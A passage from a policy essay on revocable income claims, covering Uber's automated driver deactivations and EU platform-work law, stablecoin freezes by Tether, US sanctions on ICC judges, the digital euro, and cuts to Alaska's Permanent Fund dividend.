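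The appeal court wanted evidence of what the staff had contributed. Uber could not explain how they had influenced the decisions on three of the drivers, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted those drivers or heard their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that Uber's risk team worked in Kraków, and that Uber had not shown the team's part to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court found Uber in breach of Article 22 in these three cases. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account.

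### What makes human review meaningful

European data protection authorities ask whether the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision. Two Uber employees could formally meet that standard and still approve whatever the software flagged. The court also considered whether anyone had spoken to the driver, which is useful because a conversation can bring out facts the software never had, such as a closed road that explains a detour. But an interview can also be a formality, and the fourth driver's interview does not prove that Uber decided correctly.

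A better test would be how often reviewers disagree with the software, as with UnitedHealth's medical directors. Suppose 100 of 10,000 drivers commit fraud, and the software catches 90 of them but also flags 2% of the 9,900 honest drivers. It flags 288 drivers, of whom 198, or 69%, are honest. A team that investigated these cases properly would clear about two-thirds of the drivers. If the team instead confirmed 95% of the flags, most of the drivers it removed would be honest. Outsiders need the company's figures on flags and reversals to apply this test.

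### What the drivers obtained

The court ordered Uber to explain the three decisions. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the rulings (Metikoš, 2023), sets out what companies must disclose: which factors they considered and roughly how much weight each carried, in enough detail for the person to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that disclosure would expose trade secrets, and Uber warned that drivers could use the information to get around its fraud checks. The court replied that these concerns could justify withholding some details but not everything.

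Six months later, two of the drivers, from Britain and Portugal, still had no adequate explanation. The district court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the case. The €584,000 equals 146 days at the daily rate. The payment was a penalty for withholding an explanation, not compensation for lost fares. Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports that the court found Uber had explained the third driver's dismissal well enough.

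In a separate case, an Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to reinstate and compensate six drivers, as Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process* describes. This was a default judgment, given because Uber had not put up a defence, so the court did not test Uber's evidence.

The 2023 rulings also left a gap in the right to an explanation, which the court held applies only when software makes the decision alone. A company that adds real human review can therefore refuse to explain the software's part, even if the software's score largely determined the reviewer's decision. Metikoš objects that the GDPR's wording also allows a broader reading, which the Austrian data protection authority had adopted in 2020. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it held in a credit-scoring case that a score can itself be an automated decision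 if the lender relies on it heavily.

### Article 22 since the rulings

Lawmakers have moved towards allowing more automated decisions. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. This would make it easier for platforms to justify automatic blocks, though drivers would keep the right to contest them. Britain kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced this with rules that permit most fully automated decisions, provided that people can object and obtain human intervention.

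Regulators have meanwhile enforced the existing rule more severely. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The case began with a complaint that a French human rights group filed in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, lists the decisions that involved no human: temporary blocks for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent blocks for low ratings.

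Uber disputes part of this and plans to appeal. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that its fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and excludes drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it does not measure how many people the practice affected. The size of the fine may deter other platforms, but none of the money goes to the drivers. A Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action seeking compensation for them.

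### What the directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers platform work and goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that causes the worker equivalent harm. The rule has no exception for contracts or consent. Platforms must employ enough people with the training and authority to override the software, and may not punish them for doing so.

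For these decisions, and for a refusal to pay for completed work, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can also discuss the facts with a contact person. These duties apply whether software makes the decision or "supports" it, which closes the gap left by the Amsterdam court.

She can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a reasoned written answer within two weeks of her request. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or compensate her if correction is impossible. The deadline for correction can therefore pass before the answer is due. If a delivery company suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, the company must correct an unlawful suspension by 15 March but has until 24 March to answer her. The directive does not require the company to restore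 her account while she waits.

Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux who worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. A courier earning that little is unlikely to have savings to live on during a two-week review.

The platform answers the request for review itself. A worker who wants an outside decision needs the "impartial dispute resolution" that each country must provide, usually in a court. Unions and other organisations can bring the case for her or support it. A judge can order the platform to produce evidence, including confidential material, so it could not defeat the claim simply by calling its fraud rules a trade secret. If she shows facts suggesting that the platform removed her for exercising these rights, the platform must generally prove that it had another reason.

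Successful complaints should also help other workers. When a decision infringes someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing or abandoning the software. Robodebt's administrators took no comparable duty seriously and corrected one debt at a time. Data protection authorities can enforce the duty with fines as large as those under the GDPR, but they first have to learn that a platform has restored one account without fixing the faulty rule.

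The directive does much less to limit the grounds for suspension. Platforms must disclose them but can still choose strict ones. If a contract lets a platform remove anyone rated below 4.6, a human reviewer can correctly confirm that a courier's average is 4.5, and the removal may infringe none of her rights. She has a better chance of challenging it if a court finds that she is an employee, because national dismissal law then limits the company's reasons for ending her work. If the facts show that the platform directs and controls her, the court must presume that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. But the Commission estimates that only about one in five platform workers is wrongly classed as self-employed, so the presumption would not help most of them.

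Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) notes that the genuinely self-employed still get most of the directive's rights concerning software. However, the directive's article on explanations and reviews excludes "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation for people and firms that sell to consumers through online intermediaries. Some self-employed drivers might be business users. A human would still have to decide whether to suspend them, but these drivers would have to rely on the earlier regulation for reasons and a complaints procedure.

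A platform can also reduce a worker's income without touching her account, by offering her fewer or worse-paid trips. In 2026 the foundation WIE International brought a collective claim against Uber over automated pay and trip allocation, which it argues also breach Article 22. Its summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, cites a preliminary analysis by economists it hired, in which 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The court has not yet tested that figure. If the claim is right, a rule about suspensions does not cover much of a platform's power over workers' income, because a driver who gradually gets fewer offers may never receive a decision that she can ask anyone to review.

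Uber's fraud software in the Amsterdam case followed fixed rules, as Robodebt's did. A more capable AI could ask a driver about a detour and compare her answer with traffic records. That might be a better hearing than the Kraków team gave. The directive would let a platform use such an AI to prepare the case, but a human would still have to decide.

### Four countries at the deadline

Few workers could use these rights at the deadline. In late November 2026, Human Rights Watch reported that only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia had adopted the directive into national law, and that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law. On the day of the deadline, the Hungarian news site 444, citing EUobserver, also listed Lithuania as having adopted it and reported that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of it.

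A directive generally binds governments, and a worker cannot enforce it directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin therefore still had to rely on German law and on Article 22, which applies in every member state without national legislation. The Commission can take governments that miss the deadline to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in adopting an earlier directive on whistleblowers. Some governments may be waiting to see whether the EU weakens the new rules, as employers' groups have asked.

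### An arbitrator in Seattle

A Seattle ordinance that took effect in July 2021 let ride-hailing drivers challenge a deactivation before a neutral arbitrator outside the company, until a state law replaced the city's regulation of their work. An arbitrator who can order reinstatement should be quicker and cheaper than a court.

Since January 2025, a second Seattle ordinance has covered food couriers and other app-based workers. It requires companies to have reasonable grounds for deactivating an account, have a human review the decision and, in most cases, give 14 days' notice, so a courier can keep earning while she disputes it. She first complains to the company and can then go to the city's labour office or a court. Uber and Instacart, a grocery delivery company, argued that the ordinance was too vague and violated their freedom of speech. A federal judge refused to suspend it while the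 case continued, and an appeals court upheld her decision. These rulings allowed the city to enforce the ordinance but did not settle whether it is constitutional.

### The case for suspending first

Two weeks' notice would be reckless if a passenger had reported an assault. The platform cannot know that night whether the report is true, but losing some income to a wrongful suspension is far less serious than the assault another passenger could suffer if a dangerous driver stayed on the road. Seattle's ordinance therefore lets companies act immediately in cases of egregious misconduct. Identity checks also protect passengers, because someone unlicensed may be driving on a licensed driver's account.

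Deactivating a driver for fraud is usually less urgent. A driver who inflates fares takes money from passengers, and one who accepts trips without completing them leaves people stranded, but the platform can refund a fare afterwards. It could also withhold a disputed payment while the driver continues to work. Speed matters more when an organised group uses many accounts at once, because losses can mount before anyone has read the files.

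Under the directive, a platform can still react quickly if it has someone on duty who can read a passenger's report and suspend the driver within minutes. That person can give the driver written reasons at the same time without naming the passenger. Failed selfie checks are harder to handle because there may be thousands a day. The directive also does not specify whether locking an account until the worker takes a clearer photo counts as a restriction. A strict reading would require staff to approve even trivial locks, and people who approve hundreds an hour are likely to approve them without thinking.

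### Moving to another platform

A driver with accounts on both Uber and Bolt, a rival, can switch apps within minutes of a block. She may lose little if the other app has enough passengers to replace her lost trips. But if she earned €600 a week on the blocked app and €200 on the other, she would need three more trips for every one she already gets on the second app, at the same fares, to replace her income. The second app cannot provide those trips in a town where the blocked app is the only busy one.

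Being blocked by one platform can also affect a driver's work on others. Ropes & Gray reports that private hire companies in London must notify Transport for London, which licenses drivers, when they dismiss one. An unfounded fraud accusation could therefore jeopardise the licence a driver needs to work for any platform in the city. The union in the Amsterdam case says that since 2018 it has seen more than 1,000 drivers who alleged that a company had wrongly accused them of fraud and closed their accounts without recourse.

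The directive gives workers a right to take their ratings and reviews elsewhere. Platforms must provide free tools for this and, on request, send the data directly to another company. That would help a courier with five years of good reviews who wants to leave a platform. But the directive does not oblige the new platform to give those reviews any weight, and a 4.8 rating may not mean the same thing on both platforms. A platform with a waiting list could ignore her reviews, and one that is short of couriers might accept her without any. Her ratings will help least if she has to explain that her last platform removed her for fraud.

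## Digital money and bank accounts that can be frozen

A courier who moves to another platform still needs an account to receive her pay, and a pensioner who wins an appeal needs one to receive the back payments. Anyone who can freeze an account can cut off the holder's wages, benefits and savings all at once, without disputing the holder's right to any of them.

Banks have long frozen accounts when courts ordered it. Private companies that issue dollar stablecoins, digital tokens they promise to redeem for dollars, can similarly freeze the tokens of holders who may never have dealt with them. The two largest dollar stablecoins are Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC. People use them to trade other digital assets and to hold or send dollars without a US bank account.

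### How an issuer freezes a token

A stablecoin balance is an entry in a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The ledger records how many tokens each address holds, and the owner of an address uses a secret key to send them. A program called a smart contract carries out each transfer, and the token's issuer controls that program.

To freeze an address, the issuer adds it to a blocked list in the contract, and every transfer from it then fails. The owner keeps her key and still sees her balance, but she cannot spend it. A blocked address can still receive USDT, according to *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), a comparison of conventional and blockchain-based finance. An employer unaware of the freeze could therefore keep paying wages into it. If many people keep tokens in a shared pool at a single address, blocking that address would freeze everyone's money.

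Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue the same number to another address. This lets the company return stolen money without the thief's key, but mistakes are harder to correct than a mistaken freeze, which Tether can lift. An owner whose tokens were destroyed has to seek compensation.

A court order served on a bank can have the same immediate effect, but a judge decides whether to freeze the money, and the account holder knows which court to go to. Courts can use the blocked list too. In May 2025, buyers of a failed cryptocurrency called $LIBRA asked a New York court to freeze about 57.7 million USDC in two wallets. In *Hurlock v. Kelsier Ventures*, Judge Rochon (2025) ordered Circle to do so without first notifying the defendants, because a warning would have given them time to move the money. But she gave her reasons, required the buyers to send the defendants the order by the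 next day, and set a hearing for 9 June. She lifted the freeze on 19 August, twelve weeks after imposing it, because the buyers had not justified it, according to Cahill (2025), a law firm on the defence side.

### How much issuers freeze, and for whom

Tether froze more than $2.24 billion at 4,858 addresses in the twelve months to about mid-2026, according to *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?*, a guide from EMM Legal, a law firm that sells help with such cases. That is about 1.2% of the $183 billion of USDT in circulation. The average of about $460,000 per address is far more than most people who live on a monthly payment would hold, though a few huge balances can raise the average even if many others are small.

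Estimates of the total value of frozen stablecoins vary. DL News reported that Tether's own count had passed $3.2 billion by mid-September 2025. *StableAML* (2026), a paper on detecting money laundering, cites research that found freezes of over $4 billion in USDT and over $1 billion in USDC. According to ForkLog, the analytics firm Elliptic counted only about $2.5 billion across all issuers at the end of 2025, in about 5,700 wallets. Tether destroyed more than half of the USDT it froze that year, and Elliptic may have left destroyed tokens out of its count.

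Many freeze requests come from police. Tether works with more than 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries, and they often ask for a freeze before starting formal proceedings. Since December 2023, Tether has also had a policy of freezing wallets on the US sanctions list, and it sometimes acts on its own analysis of suspicious transactions. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026) notes that Circle's terms reserve a similar power over "Blocked Addresses".

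The contract follows a rule as simple as Robodebt's, but deciding which addresses to block is difficult. Software already helps with that decision. *StableAML* describes a dataset for training machine-learning models to recognise laundering, using 68 features of wallet behaviour. A more capable system might catch more thieves and clear more bystanders. But if it screened ten million addresses and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would still flag 1,000 innocent ones, and an issuer could block them automatically before anyone had reviewed their cases.

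### The case for freezing quickly

A thief can pass stolen tokens through several wallets while the victim's lawyer is still drafting a court application. In some cases, thieves have moved the tokens before Tether, the issuer, finished blocking the address. If the issuer blocks the address after a telephone call from the police, the tokens are still there when a court is ready to decide who owns them.

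Freezes and seizures of digital money can involve large sums. In February 2026, US authorities announced the seizure of nearly $61 million in USDT linked to "pig butchering", a fraud in which someone gains a victim's trust, often by feigning romance, and then steers them into a fake investment. Tether (2025) says it helped Brazilian authorities freeze R$32 million in a case involving fraud and the country's instant payment system. In January 2026, Tether froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, and in April it froze more than $344 million in two wallets that the US Treasury had tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that victims of terrorism with unpaid court judgments are now trying to collect from the Iranian money.

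These figures show how much money issuers stopped, not how much reached victims. They still strongly support freezing first when money is about to disappear, because an issuer can lift a mistaken freeze but usually cannot recover money that a thief has cashed out. The same reasoning gives much less support to a months-long freeze, and almost none to destroying tokens before the holder has had a hearing.

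### Ten wallets in Thailand

EMM Legal advises holders to find out who requested the freeze, save their transaction records, and send Tether evidence of where the money came from. Finding out who requested the freeze may be difficult, because Tether usually gives no warning and little explanation. If the police requested it, holders also have to persuade the police. Holders can sue, but Tether can act faster than any court.

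Few holders get their addresses unblocked. Tether unblocked 3.6% of the addresses it froze in 2025, according to the security firm BlockSec. In 2021, *CeFi vs. DeFi* found that eight of 449 blocked addresses had been unblocked. As with South Africa's rejected appeals, the low rate alone does not show how many of the original decisions were wrong.

In a New York federal court, two Thai businessmen, Nutthawat Rukthammachalern and Natthawat Kasamvilas, are challenging Tether's power to freeze USDT. On 30 October 2025, Tether blocked ten addresses holding 42.4 million USDT within two and a half minutes, according to The Defiant's *Tether Froze $42.4 Million Three Months Before A Seizure Warrant, Lawsuit Says*. The men say Tether acted on an informal request from an agent of Homeland Security Investigations, a US law enforcement agency. When they contacted the company two days later, it referred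 them to the agent and, they say, gave no legal basis for the freeze.

A magistrate judge in North Carolina issued a seizure warrant on 19 February 2026, 112 days after the freeze, ordering Tether to destroy the tokens and issue new ones to a government wallet. According to CryptoPotato's *Two Thai Businessmen Sue Tether Over $42.4M USDT Freeze*, the investigators had traced money from a pig-butchering fraud and identified one of the wallets, which held about $26.1 million, as a place where the launderers gathered funds. Tether calls the lawsuit "baseless" and an attempt to interfere with its work for law enforcement.

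The businessmen argue that an agent's informal request is not legal process. They say they bought the tokens from third parties, never had an account with Tether and never accepted its terms, according to Exame's *Tether é processada após bloquear US$ 42 milhões em USDT de empresários* (2026). They also want the interest Tether earned on the reserves behind their tokens during the freeze. At 4%, $42.4 million earns about $140,000 a month, so a long freeze costs the issuer nothing and may earn it money.

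As of early September 2026, Tether had not answered in court, and the men's separate request for the return of the money, filed in North Carolina on 31 July, was still pending. If the investigators are right about the fraud, the men may have no right to the money. But Tether could not have known that for certain in October, and it could also freeze the money of a holder whose only mistake was accepting payment from the wrong customer. For those 112 days, Tether decided on the freeze and could lift it, so the men held only a revocable permission unless a court was willing to intervene. Circle has been more cautious in one respect, refusing to reissue frozen USDC without clear legal authority.

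### What the GENIUS Act adds

The U.S. Congress's *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires the stablecoin issuers licensed under it to be able to block, freeze and reject unlawful transactions. American exchanges may not offer a foreign issuer's stablecoin unless that issuer can and will obey any "lawful order" to seize, freeze or destroy tokens.

The definition of a lawful order gives holders some protection. The order must come from a court or an authorised federal agency and identify the tokens or accounts with "reasonable particularity". It must also be subject to review or appeal "as provided by law", so the holder's actual rights depend on other statutes. The definition does not require anyone to notify the holder. It covers only orders that an issuer must obey. An informal request like the one the Thai businessmen describe would probably not qualify, but the definition does not stop an issuer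 from acting on one voluntarily.

In April 2026, FinCEN and OFAC (2026), the US Treasury's offices for financial crime and sanctions, proposed rules for stablecoin issuers. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains that issuers would have to check the identity of only their direct customers but be able to freeze tokens held by anyone. An issuer may therefore have to freeze the money of someone whose name it does not know, with nowhere to send a notice. The agencies took comments until 9 June 2026 and proposed that the rules take effect twelve months after they become final, according to Morrison Foerster's *Treasury Proposes New AML/CFT and Sanctions Obligations for Payment Stablecoin Issuers*. Issuers would not have to comply before mid-2027.

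The Act also does not change the Treasury's power to block dollar stablecoin transactions. That power matters most to people on the sanctions list, who can lose much more than their stablecoins.

### The sanctioned judges

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on at least six of its judges and three of its prosecutors. One of the judges, Nicolas Guillou of France, had authorised arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and its former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The US government argues that the court has no authority over Americans or Israelis because neither country has joined it.

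Guillou told *Le Monde* that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, according to heise online's *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*. He booked a hotel in France through Expedia, which cancelled the booking within hours. His Canadian colleague Kimberly Prost says in The Guardian's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed* (2026) that she lost her credit cards and her Amazon and Google accounts.

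US sanctions bind American companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but they do not generally bind a French bank dealing in euros with a French judge. Even so, Guillou's bank cancelled his Visa card because Visa's network is American, according to *ICC judge urges EU to block US sanctions*. Telegrafi's *Trump has targeted the former judge of the Special Court* reports that a French bank with ties to the United States closed his accounts. Banks that handle dollars depend on American banks and regulators, and they have little reason to risk a large penalty to keep one customer. In 2014, the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay US authorities almost $9 billion for breaking sanctions.

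A sanctioned person can ask the US Treasury to remove her from the list, but the Treasury is then reviewing its own decision. She can also sue in an American court, but these courts usually defer to the president on foreign policy. Guillou met EU officials in Brussels and urged them to block the sanctions. The EU's blocking statute, adopted in 1996, forbids European companies to comply with certain US sanctions and lets people recover damages. It covers only sanctions that the European Commission has added to its list. Even then, a bank may prefer a penalty in Europe to losing its business in America. When the EU used the statute to protect trade with Iran in 2018, many large companies left Iran anyway.

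Euronews (2026) reported on 18 February, six months after the sanctions, that Guillou still could not use most credit cards. He was still entitled to his salary but had lost many of the usual ways to spend it. The case shows that a government can act through a few companies to restrict payments by someone outside its territory. Visa and Mastercard handle 61% of card transactions in Europe, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *EU Parliament approves legal framework for the digital euro*. The case does not show that ordinary Europeans risk losing their cards, because it involves a handful of prominent people and a political decision.

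### Money with conditions built in

A freeze stops every payment, whereas programmable money stops only some. Each unit has its own rules, so it might buy food but not alcohol, or become worthless after 31 December. If the 68-year-old pensioner receives €900 that expires at the end of each month, she can pay her rent but cannot save for a new boiler, even though the pensions office has paid her in full.

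Governments can already restrict spending without creating a new form of money. American food benefits arrive on a card that shops accept only for eligible groceries. A recipient may still hold a claim if a legislature sets the condition and she can appeal when the shop's software wrongly rejects an item. But if the administrator can change the list of permitted goods overnight, she has only a permission to spend, even if the payment itself is secure.

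The European Commission's 2023 proposal for a digital euro, an electronic currency that the European Central Bank would guarantee, rules out programmable money. No unit could be limited to certain goods or expire on a set date. The proposal does allow conditional payments if the payer and payee both agree. A homeowner could arrange for a builder's payment to go through when the work is finished, much like Hohfeld's escrow.

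The clause would make it harder for a government to restrict the currency itself, but an agency could still pay benefits onto a restricted card. The clause also would not prevent freezes, because banks and payment firms would run people's digital euro accounts and would still have to obey court orders and EU sanctions.

The clause was also still under negotiation in the second half of 2026. *Euro digitale, il Parlamento dice 'sì'* (Bonini, 2026) reports that the European Parliament voted on 9 July to open talks with the Commission and the member states, over objections from two right-wing groups, and that the talks were to begin on 13 July. The negotiators aimed for final approval by the end of the year, which would allow a launch in 2029.

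The digital euro is partly a response to the dependence that the judges experienced. Supporters want to make Europe less reliant on American payment companies while keeping cash, according to trend.at's *EU-Parlament für Verhandlungen über digitalen Euro bereit* (2026). The proposal includes an offline version that would let two people pay each other directly from their devices. Mondaq's *The Establishment Of A Digital Euro* explains that no third party would take part in such a payment, so none could refuse it at that moment. But the payer would first need to load the money onto her device, and somebody could stop her.

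### Cash, self-held assets and the basic account

A holder of the stablecoin USDT can exchange it for another currency in minutes, but once it is frozen she cannot send it to anyone. This favours people who expect a freeze, including thieves, over those who have no reason to expect one.

Cash is the simplest protection against account freezes because nobody can disable it remotely. Guillou can buy groceries and pay for a meal with it, but he cannot book a flight online. Cash is also easy to steal and awkward for large payments. Most wages and benefits arrive by bank transfer, so someone whose account is frozen cannot withdraw next month's income as cash.

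Bitcoin and Ether have no issuer that can block an address, so someone who keeps her own key can send them even if every bank has closed her account. USDT lacks this protection because Tether can block an address through its contract, regardless of who holds the key. For someone living on a monthly income, self-held assets are at best an emergency reserve, since few landlords accept Bitcoin and its price moves a great deal. If a pensioner put €1,000 into Bitcoin and the price fell by 20% before her rent was due, she would be €200 short. To get euros she would need a willing buyer or an exchange, and the exchange could freeze her account.

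A 2014 EU directive gives anyone legally resident in the EU the right to a basic bank account with transfers, cash withdrawals and a payment card, even if they have no fixed address. A bank can refuse if opening the account would break the rules against money laundering, and can generally refuse someone who already has a similar account. It can close a basic account only for listed reasons, such as the customer deliberately using it for a crime or making no transactions for two years. In most cases it must give two months' written notice and explain how to complain to an outside authority.

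These terms give the holder of a basic account a claim, which cash and Bitcoin do not, because nobody has a duty to restore them once they are lost. A judge under US sanctions could use such an account to receive his salary and pay his rent in euros. But the account's card would probably run on Visa's or Mastercard's network, so he would still have trouble paying for a hotel.

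## Alaska's dividend and public claims on AI capital

A basic bank account lets a pensioner receive her money safely, but it does not oblige anyone to send it. If most income came from machines, a public fund could own some of them and pay everyone a share of the returns. Alaska has a fund of this kind, built on oil money, that has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. Politicians now decide the size of the dividend each year, even though state law contains a formula for it. Software played no part in that change, so the case is evidence about who controls a public payment, however the state administers it.

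### The fund and the formula

In 1976, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to create the Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties, and of some related income, goes into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed the fund, wanted to save part of the oil money for later generations and to keep the government from wasting it.

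Oil now contributes little to the fund's growth. Draft accounts in Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *September 2 2026 APFC Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting* (2026) value the fund at $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026. Over the previous twelve months, it received $535 million in mineral revenue and earned about $10.1 billion on its investments. A fund that owned shares in AI companies would also depend mainly on investment returns.

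The formula for the dividend has three steps:

1. Add up the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years and take 21% of the total.
2. Set aside half of that amount for dividends.
3. Divide it equally among the eligible residents, who must generally have lived in Alaska for the whole qualifying year.

If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, 21% of that would be $4.2 billion. Half of this amount, $2.1 billion, would give 600,000 people $3,500 each. The legislature first planned to pay long-term residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled that this denied newcomers equal protection.

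### The 2016 veto

In May 2016, after a crash in oil prices, the legislature followed the formula and budgeted about $1.36 billion for dividends. Governor Bill Walker crossed out the figure and replaced it with $695.65 million. The legislature could have overridden him with a three-quarters majority but did not hold a vote. Each eligible resident received $1,022, about half what the legislature had approved.

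One serving and two former legislators sued. They had to overcome a clause in Alaska's constitution that forbids the state to dedicate revenue, meaning to commit it to a particular purpose in advance. The 1976 amendment had made an exception for the Permanent Fund and sent the fund's income to the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". The challengers argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money should have passed to residents automatically, leaving the governor nothing to veto.

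The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held that the exception covered money going into the fund but not income coming out. The legislature could keep the income in a separate account, but it still had to decide each year how to spend it. The judges found almost no sign that legislators or voters in 1976 had intended the much larger change the challengers described. The court wrote that unless voters amend the constitution again, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

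By then the formula had been in place for more than three decades, and in 1994 the same court had described the transfer as automatic. But the legislature had also approved the money in every budget since 1982, apparently in case the constitution required it. The court held that earlier legislatures' beliefs about the dividend did not affect its legal status. Alaska's payment record, like the 68-year-old woman's six years of punctual payments, did not prove that anyone was obliged to pay.

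### What Alaskans received in 2026

The formula is still in state law, but the state has not followed it since 2015. Sabbatini (2026) reports in *First the House budget had no PFD* that Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed the full amount in all eight of his budgets and that the legislature rejected it every time. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) records how the total shrank during the latest round.

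| Stage of the 2026 budget | Total for dividends | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| Governor's request, following the formula | $2,366 million | about $3,650 |
| House version | $992 million | about $1,500 |
| Final budget | $674 million | $1,000 |

Residents also received a one-off $200 for energy costs. The $3,650 estimate comes from a state budget presentation on the Alaska Legislature's website, dating from before the fiscal year closed. Keithley (2026), who campaigns against dividend cuts, estimates in *The Friday column* that the formula would have paid roughly $3,900. On either estimate, Alaskans received about a third of what the formula would have given them, even including the energy payment.

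The legislature had reasons for paying less. Bert Stedman, co-chair of the Senate's finance committee, said that the state's schools were "literally falling apart", according to KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The fund now supplies most of the state's general-purpose money. It is due to transfer $4 billion for the current year, and about a sixth of that goes to the $1,000 dividend. The rest pays for services that Alaskans might otherwise have to fund through an income or sales tax.

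Economists reply that a dividend cut works like a regressive tax. The state estimated the full dividend at $3,650, but people received $1,200. The $2,450 difference is about 12% of a $20,000 income and 1.2% of a $200,000 income.

The constitution protects the fund's principal much better than the dividend, since nobody can spend the principal without another amendment. But it does not protect the principal against inflation. State law also has a formula for offsetting inflation, which the legislature has often ignored. For fiscal years 2016 to 2027, the formula called for about $17.5 billion, and the legislature approved $12.8 billion.

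### Nestor's pension

Legislators can take away Social Security pensions, just as they can Alaska's oil dividend. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress has this power even when Americans have paid payroll taxes for decades.

Nestor had moved to the United States from Bulgaria in 1913 and qualified for an old-age pension in November 1955. Eight months later the government deported him for having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s. Congress had passed a law in 1954 that ended the pensions of people deported for that reason, so the agency stopped his. A lower court ruled in his favour, holding that he had already earned the pension and that it was his property.

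The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It reasoned that a pension, unlike an annuity bought under a contract, depended on a worker's earnings record and not on how much tax he had paid. Congress had also reserved the right to "alter, amend, or repeal" any part of the scheme, and the judges thought Congress needed that freedom because nobody could predict economic conditions decades ahead.

Congress still could not cut benefits in a wholly arbitrary way, but the court would uphold a cut that had any rational justification. The judges supplied one themselves, that a pensioner living abroad does not spend his money in the American economy, and said it did not matter whether Congress had actually had this in mind.

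Unlike many recipients in the earlier cases, Nestor got a hearing before an outside body, a court with full power to order payment if the agency had misread the 1954 law. His appeal failed because the agency had applied the law correctly and Congress was free to change it. In Hohfeld's terms, he had a claim against the agency but no immunity from Congress.

Alaskans are more exposed than Nestor was, because Congress had to pass a new law to end his pension, whereas Alaska's politicians can pay less without changing the formula. Once the budget is law, an eligible resident has a claim to that year's $1,000 but only a revocable permission for the next year's dividend. If the state wrongly decided that she had lived elsewhere, an appeal could win her the $1,000 but not the $3,650 set by the formula.

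### Why legislatures keep this power

If the 1982 legislature could have permanently committed half of the fund's income, voters in 2026 would have had no say over money their schools needed. Every other group would have wanted the same guarantee, until elected representatives had little left to decide. The framers of Alaska's constitution called dedicated revenue a "fiscal evil" in the 1950s for this reason. They wanted everyone who sought public money to make a case for it each year. Anchorage Daily News' *Court ruling on permanent fund dividend cut removes one distraction* (2017) welcomed the Wielechowski decision because it left the choice to sitting officials instead of "legislators and governors of yesteryear".

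This is a good argument for letting a legislature change the formula, but a weaker one for leaving the formula in law and ignoring it. After the ruling, the losing side complained that governors and legislators could now disregard mandatory language in a statute, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court upholds PFD veto*. A voter who reads the law can't tell from it what she will be paid. But the yearly vote is public, and she can hold her representatives accountable for it. The 2026 budget passed by 21 votes to 19 in the House and 17 to 3 in the Senate, according to KYUK's *Alaska lawmakers adjourn one session and begin another to mull tax breaks* (2026).

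The argument also assumes that recipients can defend themselves by voting. Most Alaskans have other income, and losing two-thirds of a dividend does not ruin them. In an automated economy, a cut of that size could leave people unable to pay for food or rent long before the next election. If the government also no longer needed their work or taxes, their votes might be their only leverage.

A constitutional amendment offers a compromise. In January 2026, Dunleavy proposed one that would split the fund's yearly payout equally between dividends and public services (KTOO, *Dunleavy introduces sales tax, new dividend formula*, 2026). It would have raised the next dividend to about $3,200. Voters could still have changed the rule later, but only if two-thirds of both chambers had first agreed to put the change to them. The legislature might also have been able to reduce the dividend by drawing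 less from the fund, since the proposal capped the draw at 5% a year and apparently set no minimum. But that would have cut the money for its own spending by the same amount, which would have been a strong deterrent.

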